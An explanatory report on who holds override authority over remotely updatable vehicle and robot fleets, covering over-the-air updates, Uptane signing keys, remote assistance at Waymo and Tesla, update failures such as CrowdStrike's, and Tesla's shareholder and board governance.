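# Who Holds Override Authority over Large Fleets of Remotely Updatable Robots and Vehicles

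## What does it mean to control a fleet remotely?

Many cars, drones, robotaxis (self-driving taxis) and humanoid robots keep a data connection to the company that makes or runs them. The company can use that connection to install new software, send instructions, and restrict the machine or switch it off. A fleet is a large number of machines of the same make that run the same software and that one operator can reach in this way.

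Before carmakers could connect to cars remotely, they had little power over a car once the buyer drove it away. Now they keep some power for years after the sale, and others, including regulators, shareholders, governments and owners, want a share of it. Override authority is the legal or practical ability to impose a change on a fleet against the wishes of others who have a say.

### What can change from a distance

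An over-the-air (OTA) update is new software sent to a machine by radio or internet, with no visit to a workshop. Most updates are routine, but one that Tesla sent to its Model 3 in May 2018 changed how quickly the car could stop. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, had declined to recommend the car after it took 152 feet to stop from 60 mph, 7 feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised a fix within days, and he said the rollout began on 25 May (Fortune, 2018). On a retest the car stopped in 133 feet. Tesla had changed the software for the antilock brakes without altering the brakes themselves. The testers also noticed that the mirror and steering-wheel controls now worked differently. An update can include several changes, and a driver who wants the shorter braking distance gets the others too.

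Remote disablement means making a machine, or one of its functions, unusable from a distance. Tesla had sold some Model S and Model X cars with 75 kWh batteries that software limited to 60 kWh. In September 2017, as Hurricane Irma threatened Florida, Tesla remotely lifted the limit. Morris (2017), in *How Tesla Is Helping Florida Drivers Escape Hurricane Irma*, reported that the change added about 30 miles of range and would last through 16 September. Tesla upgraded every eligible car registered in Florida, according to Fortune (2017), and most owners found out when they started the car and saw the new figure. Tesla could also restore the limit remotely, which would be a mild form of disablement, and most of these owners had chosen neither the start date nor the end date.

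A remote command makes a machine act or stop immediately without changing its software. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, needs such commands when it gets stuck, because nobody on board can drive it out. In Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Musk tells shareholders on 3 December that Tesla staff move stuck vehicles remotely and that the software to let owners do so is unfinished. Tesla still plans to sell a few Cybercabs before the end of the month, so if an early buyer's car gets stuck, Tesla may be the only one able to move it.

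Behaviour policy is the set of software rules that determine what a machine will and will not do, such as whether it may exceed a speed limit. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes how Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, removed freeway trips from its whole American network in November 2026. The cars were mechanically as fit for freeways as before. The terms overlap here, because Waymo disabled a function by changing a rule. Other policy changes are much harder to put into words. On 21 November, Tesla began sending North American drivers version 15 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system. Tesla rates the new version 25 times better than the last at handling critical safety situations, according to *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), an account of the shareholder meeting by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. This large change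 in how the car drives comes from a trained model, so outsiders will find no single rule to read and object to.

### Four powers

Control over a fleet consists of four powers: to send a change, to stop the machines, to block a change, and to appoint or remove the people who decide. Sending a change is the most direct. Stopping the machines can be cruder and may not require access to their software. Someone can block a change if they learn of it before it goes out or can forbid its use afterwards. Appointing or removing decision-makers is slow and affects the machines only indirectly, but whoever can replace the chief executive can change what the company sends.

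Waymo's trouble on the freeways shows that different parties can hold these powers. Three of its taxis drove into an active construction zone. A day later, another tried to overtake police who were forming a rolling roadblock, and it drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked that as well. The officers could stop one car, using their own vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, then barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, calling its driverless operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". While the ban stands, the DMV can also block any update that would bring back freeway driving in California. Only Waymo could send the software that removed freeways from the cars' routes.

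Waymo's owners, chiefly Alphabet, choose who runs the company; the police and the DMV do not. At Tesla, shareholders have that power, and on 3 December they re-elected board chair Robyn Denholm, co-founder JB Straubel and Musk as directors.

### Ability and right

Saying that an engineer "can" send a car an update may mean that the engineer has the technical ability or the permission to do so. The engineer has the technical ability if the car will accept the update, which depends on signing keys, the secret codes that prove an update comes from an authorised source. Permission depends on law, contract and the company's own rules.

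The ability to control a fleet and the right to do so can belong to different parties. When the DMV's order arrived, Waymo still had the software that had been driving its cars on California freeways, so it was able to continue but had no right to. The DMV had the right to forbid the driving but could not rewrite the cars' software itself, so it depended on Waymo to carry out the order. Waymo also withdrew freeway trips in Texas and Arizona, which the DMV could not have required because a California ban has no force there.

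A police officer's raised hand is a clearer case, since the law gives the officer the right to stop traffic. Waymo's cars have failed to stay stopped for such signals, and in November the company filed a recall, which legally requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect and fix it free of charge. At the end of the month, Waymo had a remedy for the freeway problem but not for this one. Until it finds one, an officer's authority over a Waymo taxi depends on software that the officer cannot inspect or correct.

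Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, similarly distinguish a robot's capability from its permission. Capability is what the robot can do with its present hardware, training and state, while permission is a relation between the robot and its surroundings, including the people it serves and the oversight in place. They would grant permission to one robot for one kind of task at one site, so a robot permitted to work in a warehouse would need separate permission to work in a care home. Updates are a particular problem for this scheme because a robot that passed its assessment may behave differently ninety days later. They would therefore confine robots that learn from the whole fleet to supervised work, unless each site controls which changes it accepts.

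Eide and Holt work for Wybe Labs, which devised the certificates that the paper recommends, and they concede that they have not validated the thresholds by experiment. The distinction doesn't depend on the thresholds, but it does need extending. Eide and Holt mostly ask what a robot has permission to do, and with a fleet one also has to ask who has permission to change it.

### Why scale matters

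A faulty rule in a fleet's software is present in every car, so it can cause the same failure across the fleet, whereas a careless human driver endangers the people near one car.

Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Suppose that each of *N* machines has a probability *p* of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is *Np*, whether or not the failures have a common cause. The spread around that average is another matter. If the correlation between any two machines is *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is

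*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

Suppose a fleet has 4,488 cars, the size of Waymo's fleet in its November recalls, and each car has a one-in-a-thousand chance (*p*) of failing on a given day, a figure invented for illustration. On average, four or five cars fail each day. If they fail independently (*ρ* = 0), the standard deviation is about 2, and a day with twenty failures would be extremely rare. If one fault affects every car at once (*ρ* = 1), the standard deviation is about 142. Nothing happens on 999 days in a thousand, and all 4,488 cars fail on the remaining day. A city that easily copes with five stalled taxis a day has no routine for several thousand in one afternoon. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 2 to about 14.

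Real faults usually fall between the extremes. Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries, although the recall covered the entire fleet. The fault appeared only when a car encountered a closed lane. Someone deliberately abusing control of the updates or commands wouldn't have to wait for such circumstances. They could choose the time and place, much as Tesla did for a good purpose in Florida in 2017, and act on all the cars there at once.

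A fleet's controller can send out a repair as quickly as a bad update. A remote update improved the Model 3's braking about a week after Consumer Reports published its poor result, and Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways before it filed the recall. Any safeguard that slows the controller to allow time for catching bad updates will sometimes delay good ones.

### How large the fleets are

Waymo's robotaxi fleet is the best known but is still small. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put it at about 4,000 vehicles in October and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Going by the recall figure, that left about 3,500 cars to add in the last weeks of the year. Tesla reports more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas.

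Privately owned cars make up far bigger fleets. 凤凰网 reported after the December meeting that about 1.7 million customers worldwide pay for Tesla's driver-assistance system. That is nearly 380 times the number of cars in Waymo's recalls, and Tesla also updates cars whose owners don't pay for the system.

Humanoid robots are newer and much harder to count. *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), from the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, cites the research firm Counterpoint's count of more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter. Estimates for the first half of the year run from 19,100 to more than 40,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, over 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000, for Chinese makers alone, from a Chinese industry alliance. The research firm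 IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), written from a robotics conference in Beijing, attributes the figure above 40,000, for China alone, to an industry report. The two highest numbers come from Chinese industry bodies, while the independent research firms' estimates range from 19,000 to 25,000. All of these figures count robots shipped, not robots in use.

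Two Chinese companies make most of the new humanoid robots. Agibot shipped about 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and Unitree more than 7,000, according to Counterpoint figures in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. Together they made up about three-quarters of world shipments, and Agibot's half-year shipments were more than twice the size of Waymo's fleet. If each maker can update the robots it has sold, two firms can change the software on most of the world's new humanoids. Of the more than 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, the American makers Tesla and Figure AI each accounted for a few hundred at most, according to estimates from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026).

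The robots' current uses also limit what we can learn from them. IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments. If a robot freezes during a dance routine, few people would go to court or to a regulator over it. Eide and Holt point to two exceptions: Agility Robotics' Digit, which works in logistics, and 1X's NEO, which the company is now shipping to homes.

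Most of the evidence on who controls a fleet comes from road vehicles, which companies have been updating remotely for years, on public roads and under regulators who can require them to explain what went wrong. Tesla's Optimus could change that, though not soon. Musk talks of building millions, which BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) calls a "robot army", and Tesla is preparing a line at its Fremont factory in California for up to a million a year in the long run. At the December meeting, he expected Tesla to make a useful Optimus at scale only around the fourth quarter of 2027, with the first deliveries to outside customers at about the same time. Tesla reports no revenue from the robot, and Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that the company's timetables have often slipped.

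## Who can technically send an update?

Waymo could take freeways off its cars' routes because the cars accept software from Waymo. At any such company, several people handle an update before it reaches a car. Most of them can stop the update, but far fewer can release it alone.

Manufacturers rarely describe their release process in detail. The closest thing to a public blueprint is Uptane, an open standard for securing software updates to road vehicles. It specifies what the servers and the car must check, but lets each manufacturer choose its own technology. This section follows one of its examples, a supplier's update to the software for an SUV's brakes.

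### From code to car

An engineer at the supplier writes the new code and a colleague reviews it. Either the reviewer or a manager can stop the change by withholding approval. The car cannot detect whether a review took place, so this safeguard depends entirely on the company's own rules.

Review is harder when the software is a trained model, because much of its behaviour comes from the training data. Whoever chooses that data has some of the reviewer's power. *RoboLineage* (2026), a paper on managing robot training, describes teams that still rely on scripts and experts' memory to decide which version to release. It proposes AI agents that record the evidence behind each decision to deploy, hold or roll back. In a trial with 500 recorded robot runs, experts had rejected 194 as training material. The agents let about 2% of those into the main training set, compared with 16% for a model that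 judged the video directly. A team that trusts such a filter gives part of the reviewer's job to the people who configure it.

A build system turns the finished code into an image, the file that the brake computer will run. Whoever runs the build system can halt the release or add code that the reviewers never saw. Uptane does not protect against such additions, because the standard excludes tampering with the build from its scope.

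The supplier, or the carmaker on its behalf, then signs a description of the image with a private key. The description includes the file's length and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A car that follows the standard won't install an image without this signature, so a signer who refuses can block it for the whole fleet. The carmaker should also confirm that the file came from the supplier. One method in Uptane's deployment guidance is a video call in which the supplier gives the hashes and the carmaker compares them with its own.

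The carmaker then uploads the image to the first of two servers, the image repository, which stores every approved image and which people update perhaps once or twice a month. The second server, the director repository, runs automatically. It looks up each car in an inventory database, selects the images that suit its parts, and signs and sends installation instructions for that car alone. An administrator can stop the update at either server. The carmaker can also widen or narrow a release by changing entries in the database.

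The carmaker should first send the update to test vehicles it has set aside. If they malfunction, the test team can stop the release before it reaches a customer. The carmaker can then release the update in stages, for example to 1% of customers' cars and then 10%, and pause if faults appear. Whoever decides when to expand the rollout can also end it.

Each car's main update computer downloads the signed descriptions from both servers and checks their signatures, expiry dates and version numbers. It also checks that the two servers' descriptions of the image match and that the image matches its hash. If any check fails, the car keeps its old software. No employee can override a failed check, but the checks establish only that the update was signed with the right keys, so a harmful update with valid signatures would still pass.

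Installation should wait until it is safe, for instance when the car is parked, and in some cars the owner can postpone it. After installation, the car reports which version it is running.

If the new brake software is worse, the carmaker may want to restore the old version. Uptane blocks this by default, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall an old version with a known security hole. Each image carries a release counter, and a car refuses any image whose counter is lower than that of its current software. To roll back, the carmaker has to give the old image a higher counter and re-sign its description with keys kept offline. The people who approved the update therefore also have to approve the rollback, and may have to do so outside working hours.

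### What a stolen key can do

Uptane grew out of The Update Framework (TUF), a general design for software updates. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues introduced TUF in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010), after finding that update systems of the time commonly relied on a single key to authenticate each file. Anyone who stole that key could install anything, and the developers often had no secure way to revoke it.

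TUF divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys. The targets role signs the descriptions of the files that machines may install. The release role, which Uptane calls snapshot, signs a list of which descriptions belong together. The timestamp role confirms, often daily, which list is the latest. The root role signs the list of keys that machines should trust for each role, including its own.

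| Keys in the thief's hands | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates from machines until other signed files expire |
| Release | Nothing without other keys |
| Targets | Nothing without other keys |
| Timestamp and release | Hide updates, and offer combinations of files that never belonged together |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Install malicious software |
| Root | All of the above, by naming new keys for every role |

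The thief also needs a way to answer the machines' requests for updates, for example by taking over a server. The table makes the targets keys look less important than they often are. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations will automate the timestamp and release roles and keep those keys on less secure machines. The targets keys may then be the only serious obstacle to the thief.

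Uptane gives both of its servers a full set of these roles. The director signs instructions all day, so its everyday keys stay online, and an attacker who takes over that server gets them all. The attacker can then choose which genuine images to install, and might pick a combination that doesn't work together. To install malicious software on a computer that does the full check, the attacker would also need the image repository's targets keys, which should be offline. Some of a car's smaller computers lack the capacity for the full check, so they verify only the director's signature and rely on the car's main update computer to do the other checks.

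The root keys should also stay offline, for instance on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. To replace them, the carmaker needs signatures from enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones. Root keyholders decide whose signatures the cars will accept, which is a technical version of the power to appoint and remove. If too many of them refuse to cooperate, a new management could dismiss them and still be unable to replace their keys remotely.

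Recovering from a key theft is slow. Uptane's guidance is to use the root keys to revoke the stolen ones and then, in most cases, bring the affected cars to a dealership, because the carmaker often can't be sure that a compromised car will actually carry out a remote repair.

Keyholders can also block updates by doing nothing, because signatures expire and must be renewed. Uptane suggests an expiry of about a day for the director's everyday files and a year for the root list. Someone other than the manufacturer can handle the renewals. Toradex, which sells an update service built on Uptane, renews its customers' files automatically while their keys are online in its cloud. Toradex's *Offline Signing Keys* warns customers who take their keys offline that they will have to renew the files themselves. A small robot maker that leaves its keys in such a cloud gives its supplier part of the power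 to send and block updates.

### Five keyholders and one boss

Threshold signing makes an update valid only if a set number of separate keyholders sign it. Uptane's guidance suggests requiring five of eight keyholders for the root role and three of four for the image repository's targets role. *Signing Keys*, the manual for the key management tool Repository Service for TUF, describes a setup ceremony in which five people must each use their own root key and together set the number of signatures that later changes will need.

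Suppose that each of five keyholders has a 5% chance of being bribed, threatened or persuaded into signing something harmful, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. If the company relies on a single keyholder, the safeguard fails 5% of the time. If it requires three of the five, the chance that at least three give way is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

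or about 0.12%. That is some 43 times safer. Handing out five keys without a threshold would have the opposite effect: if any one signature is enough, the chance of failure rises to about 23%.

A threshold also lets a company sign updates when some keyholders are unreachable. If each keyholder is unreachable 5% of the time, a company with a single keyholder can't sign on one day in twenty. Under the three-of-five rule, it can't sign only when three or more are unreachable, which again happens about 0.12% of the time.

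Now suppose that all five keyholders report to the same executive and sign whatever they are told to sign. If the executive has a 5% chance of giving a harmful order, the three-of-five rule fails 5% of the time, and the benefit of requiring three signatures is lost. If the executive has only a 1% chance of giving a harmful order, and the keyholders otherwise behave as before, the total risk is about 1.1%, most of it from the executive. That is still nearly ten times the risk with independent keyholders.

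Samuel and colleagues similarly point out that if a small organisation keeps many keys in one place, together they are only as secure as one key. They also treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key, since the machines would accept the file either way. They were thinking of intruders, and they assume that the organisation's internal processes are secure. But by the same reasoning, an executive whose staff will sign files on request effectively holds all the organisation's keys.

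Splitting keys divides authority only if the keyholders are independent enough to refuse without losing their jobs, which is hard to arrange inside one company. Uptane permits more than two servers and can require several parties to sign the same image, so a manufacturer could require an outside body's signature, but the standard doesn't oblige it to. Usually, the carmaker holds the main keys for both servers, and suppliers hold keys for their own parts.

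Outsiders can seldom tell how independent a company's keyholders are. Waymo has published its criteria for approving new releases of its driving software, which is more than most companies offer. The criteria show what reviewers consider, but not whether the chief executive could overrule them or how many people must sign. Companies disclose more about the staff who help cars on the road than about the people who can change the software in every car, though it would be useful to know as much about both. For the staff who help cars on the road, Waymo (2026) lists criminal background checks, driving histories, drug tests and checks for colour blindness.

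### Helping one car and stopping them all

Remote commands need no new software, so the release process does not apply to them. At robotaxi companies, remote assistance staff deal with individual cars. When a car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, the car sends a request for help, and an assistant views its camera feeds and responds.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. The assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and Waymo says they advise the car but don't drive it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only Waymo's Event Response Team, based in the United States, could move a stopped car.

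Tesla's remote assistants can drive its vehicles, which Tesla called a last resort in its letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies in February 2026. According to TechSpot, an operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph, which is fast enough to clear a junction or block one. If the limit is set in software, as it presumably is, whoever can send an update can raise it.

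All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. However, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, cites a finding by the federal National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Advice can therefore be enough to make a car break the law, though one case doesn't show how often cars follow bad advice.

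None of the seven companies would disclose how often assistants intervene. Markey takes the refusals as a sign that the cars may be less autonomous than advertised. The figure would also indicate how much power the assistants have as a group. If each Waymo car needed help once an hour, every assistant would get a request about every 84 seconds, and a walkout would halt the service almost at once, whereas if each car needed help once a month, few passengers would notice a walkout. Several companies told Markey that a car that can't reach an assistant in time is often designed to pull over or otherwise stop safely, so losing the assistants could have the same effect as a stop command.

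A mild version of this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant. Because all the cars shared this behaviour, so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed and cars stalled at junctions, though no one had ordered them to stop. Waymo then suspended the service.

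Suspending a service takes a different kind of authority from helping one car, because it affects the whole fleet. An assistant who wanted to cause trouble would have to do it car by car, with colleagues watching. Someone who can close a road to the whole fleet, or recall every car to its depot, can do more with one instruction. Markey's report covers help for individual cars and does not establish who can give fleet-wide orders at any of the seven companies, or whether one employee can do so alone.

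### When a bad update gets through

The worst update failure so far affected office computers, airport check-in desks and hospital systems. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows machines around the world, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike found that the new file used a 21st input, but the program on the computers supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have accessed. The company's checking tool passed the file because it also assumed 21 inputs.

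CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed crashed again at each restart before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Rollback works only if the machine still runs well enough to receive it, or keeps a working copy of the old software and can return to it on its own.

Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's main program, but the company sent this type of file to everyone at once. The crashes began almost immediately, so sending the file to a few hundred computers first would have revealed the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike later introduced staged rollouts for these files.

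Rivian, the American maker of electric pickups and SUVs, had a smaller failure on 13 November 2023. An update left the main screens blank in about 3% of its vehicles, though they could still drive. Wassim Bensaid, the company's head of software, blamed a "fat finger" error in which someone sent out the wrong build, with the wrong security certificates. Some vehicles needed physical repair. Rivian had tested the correct build, so only a trial of the exact file that customers would receive could have caught the mistake. Either one person at Rivian could choose the file alone, or a second person checked it and missed the mistake.

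Jeep's failure was more dangerous. Over the weekend of 11 October 2025, owners of Wrangler 4xe hybrids installed an update to the car's communications software, and some then lost power while driving, a few reportedly at highway speed. Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, withdrew the update and sent a fix within about a day. Until the fix arrived, it advised owners who had installed the update to avoid the hybrid and electric modes. The fault didn't appear at installation, so checking only that the update had installed correctly on a first group of cars would have missed it. Owners in that group would have had to drive for a day or so before the update went to more owners.

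Signature checks are little help with such mistakes, because the company itself sends the file. A staged rollout can help, and some arithmetic shows how much. If a fault strikes each car with probability *p* per day, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* cars over *d* days is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nd*).

In a trial of 100 cars, a fault that strikes 5% of them each day has a more than 99% chance of appearing on the first day, but rare faults are easy to miss. Waymo's closed-lane incidents, for example, occurred about once per 21,000 car-days, so a week-long trial of 100 cars would have had roughly a 3% chance of producing even one. For a 95% chance, the entire fleet, not just a trial group, would have had to drive for two weeks.

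Staging also depends on whoever controls the release. Anyone who can edit the director's database can skip the first group and offer a signed update to every car at once. Companies have a good reason to keep that option. If Waymo had started its freeway withdrawal with 1% of its cars, the other 99% would have kept driving on freeways.

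## What can shareholders and directors decide?

The people who sign and release updates work for a chief executive. In an American company, the chief executive answers to a board of directors, and shareholders elect the board. Shareholders do not vote on what an update does, so a pensioner with ten Tesla shares has only a very weak connection to the software in every Tesla.

### The division of powers

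Delaware's corporation statute, which governs most large American companies, makes the board responsible for managing the company or directing those who do. Texas, Tesla's legal home since 2024, has much the same rule. Directors meet only a few times a year, so they leave daily management to executives, who leave the release of software to engineers. The board can take back any of this authority. It could require its own approval for every change to a behaviour policy, or for any order that disables more than a hundred machines, and the executives would have to comply.

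Shareholders have binding votes on a few matters. They elect directors, and they approve or reject mergers, the sale of nearly all the company's assets, and changes to its charter. Stock exchange rules also give them a vote on most plans that pay staff in shares. Many other votes are advisory, including those on executive pay and most shareholder proposals. In 2025 one such proposal asked Tesla to invest in xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company. Denholm, who chairs the board, told CNBC that directors would not "just do what the shareholder vote comes in at" but would examine the investment and decide for themselves, according to the transcript in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), filed on 27 October.

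Federal rules let a company keep a shareholder proposal off the ballot if it concerns "ordinary business operations". A proposal that Tesla's cars should never exceed the speed limit might well be excluded for that reason. A request for a report on the safety of automated driving has a better chance of reaching the ballot, but the board can publish the report without changing the cars.

Tesla's latest ballot was even shorter. *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* (Lambert, 2026) lists three items for the meeting of 3 December: the election of three directors, an advisory vote on pay for 2025, and the choice of auditor. Shareholders had no vote on version 15 of Full Self-Driving, which Tesla had begun sending out twelve days before the meeting. According to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026), shareholders'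 questions at the meeting centred on Cybercab, Optimus and robotaxis, and their effect on jobs.

Shareholders hold the power to appoint and a weak form of the power to block. They can refuse a merger that would transfer control of the fleet, but not an update. Directors have a legal claim to all four powers because they can give executives any lawful order, but they depend on executives and engineers to carry it out.

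### The robot army and the 2025 award

On an earnings call in October 2025, Musk said he did not feel "comfortable building a robot army here, and then, you know, being ousted". He blamed ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise institutional investors on how to vote. He complained that many index funds follow their advice, so the two firms could decide his future. Denholm agreed that a large group of passive investors follows the advisers, and she was touring New York that week to win those investors over.

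In January 2024 Musk wrote on X that he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes, enough to give him influence but still let other shareholders overturn him. By October 2025 he held 15.32% of Tesla's about 3.325 billion shares, according to Glass Lewis (2025).

Founders of some technology companies avoid this problem with dual-class shares, where one class carries more votes than the other. Tesla sold its shares to the public in 2010 with one vote each. Denholm said a company cannot add a class with extra votes after going public, and Nasdaq's listing rules bar companies from diluting existing shareholders' votes this way. The board instead tried to get Musk the votes through his pay. Denholm said the board would have given him the votes without the money if it had found a way.

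The award that she and fellow director Kathleen Wilson-Thompson negotiated over seven months consists of up to 423.7 million restricted shares in twelve tranches. To earn each tranche, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value to a set level and meet an operational goal. The market value targets go up to $8.5 trillion, about six times what Tesla was worth at the time. The operational goals include delivering one million robots and having one million robotaxis in service. Musk says he needs the votes these shares carry to protect the fleet, and he would earn them partly by enlarging it.

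The size of the award closely matches his request. His 15.32% stake was about 509 million shares. Adding the award's 423.7 million gives him 933 million out of a new total of 3,749 million, or 24.9%.

Musk can vote the shares in a tranche once he earns it, but he doesn't get their economic value until seven and a half years after the award, or ten years for tranches he earns later. If he met a pair of goals in 2028, he could vote those shares from 2028 but could not sell them before 2033.

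Denholm told Bloomberg News there was a "high probability" that Musk would leave or become less engaged if shareholders voted no. In a television interview included in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025) of 28 October, Caroline Hyde asked her why Musk was the right person to have so much influence over an army of robots. Denholm replied that nobody else combined his skills in manufacturing and AI. She added that the board's purview includes "the types of evil that could be done with different types of technology", but said the chief executive and management had "an even bigger role". She accepted that directors have some responsibility for preventing misuse, but she named no rule or veto that would stop a harmful order from the chief executive.

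ISS and Glass Lewis advised shareholders to reject the award, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund opposed it. Thomas DiNapoli, who runs New York State's public pension fund as the state's comptroller, went further and urged shareholders to vote out the three directors standing for re-election (DiNapoli, 2025, *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*).

On 6 November 2025, more than 75% of the votes cast supported Musk's pay award. Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package* reported that Texas law allowed Musk to vote his own shares. His shares weren't decisive. About 73.6% of all shares were voted on another item at the same meeting. If turnout was similar for the award and Musk voted all his shares for it, about 68% of the other votes cast also supported it. The advisers whom Musk feared had lost by a wide margin, but many investors saw the vote as a decision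 on whether he would stay.

Musk had earned none of the twelve tranches by May 2026, according to IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026). His stake grew anyway, to between 20% and 22% according to figures published for 2026. Much of the increase appears to come from his 2018 stock options, which a Delaware judge had cancelled and the state's Supreme Court restored in December 2025. If the published figures exclude the unearned shares, earning all twelve tranches would now take him well past 25%.

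### What it takes to outvote a founder

Suppose that a founder holds a fraction *f* of the votes and always uses them, and that a fraction *t* of the other shares votes. To defeat the founder by a simple majority of votes cast, opponents need more than this proportion of the other votes:

1/2 + *f* / [2*t*(1 − *f*)].

| Founder's stake | All other shares vote | 69% of them vote | 60% of them vote |
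|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3% | 59% | 63% | 65% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 68% | 71% |
| 25% | 66.7% | 74% | 78% |

The middle column is close to Tesla's turnout in November 2025, again assuming that Musk voted all his shares. Musk evidently based his own calculation on full turnout. In his 2024 post, he wrote that with 25% he would lose if twice as many shareholders voted against him as for him, and that at 15% a takeover by "dubious interests" would be too easy.

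A founder with a 20% stake gains more when turnout among the other shareholders falls from 100% to 60% than from acquiring another 5% of the stock. The lower turnout raises the share of the other shareholders' votes needed to outvote the founder by about eight percentage points. With full turnout, the extra stock raises it by about four.

Some decisions need a majority of all outstanding shares, so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. The merger that Tesla and SpaceX are discussing would need such a majority, which EconoTimes put at 1.98 billion votes.

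Changing certain parts of Tesla's charter and bylaws is even harder, because it requires the support of two-thirds of all outstanding shares. In 2025 shareholders voted on a proposal to abolish that requirement, which Glass Lewis also wanted to end. Lambert reported that holders of 73.6% of the shares voted, and that 39.4% of all outstanding shares were in favour. At that turnout, the proposal needed about nine-tenths of the votes cast, and any holder of about 7% of outstanding shares could have blocked it alone. Musk held 15.32%, so if every other voter had supported the proposal without him, it would have reached only about 58% of outstanding shares. The requirement makes hasty changes difficult, but it also lets Musk, Tesla's largest shareholder, veto its removal.

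### Three directors at a time

Shareholders who wanted a new chief executive would first need a new board, and Tesla's is staggered, so only a third of its seats come up for election at each annual meeting. Shareholders re-elected Musk, Denholm and Straubel to three-year terms on 3 December and approved the advisory resolution on pay, according to *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Shareholders elect only the directors, who then choose the chair, although EconoTimes wrote that shareholders had given Denholm another term as chair.

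Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an amendment to its annual report, lists the other directors' terms. Those of Jack Hartung, James Murdoch and Musk's brother Kimbal end in 2027, and those of Ira Ehrenpreis, Joe Gebbia and Wilson-Thompson end in 2028. Opponents who won every available seat would have three of the nine after the 2027 meeting and six after the 2028 meeting. They could not dismiss Musk against the wishes of the present board until after that second meeting. They would normally need a specific cause, such as serious misconduct, to remove a director before the director's term ends.

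The board also sets the date of the annual meeting. At the end of April 2026, it had not yet chosen a date for that year's meeting, which took place almost thirteen months after the previous one.

In November 2025 Tesla shareholders voted for annual elections of every director, according to Outlook Business. Such a vote does not itself amend the charter. By October 2026 the board had decided not to bring back proposals to end the staggered terms or the two-thirds requirement, Lambert reported. The directors shareholders elected this month can therefore serve until 2029. Tesla campaigned for their re-election in *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026), arguing that continuity of leadership matters in a time of rapid technological change. According to the same page, Tesla has delivered more than 10 million vehicles.

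Directors can move much faster than shareholders. Five of the nine could dismiss Musk as chief executive in an afternoon. If he and his brother voted against, five of the other seven would have to agree. In an October 2025 letter to shareholders, Denholm warned that without Musk, Tesla "could lose significant value", though she said it could name an internal successor and mentioned Tom Zhu, its head of production. Directors who expect the share price to fall sharply are unlikely to dismiss the chief executive over a disputed update. Even if they did, Musk would remain a director and the largest shareholder.

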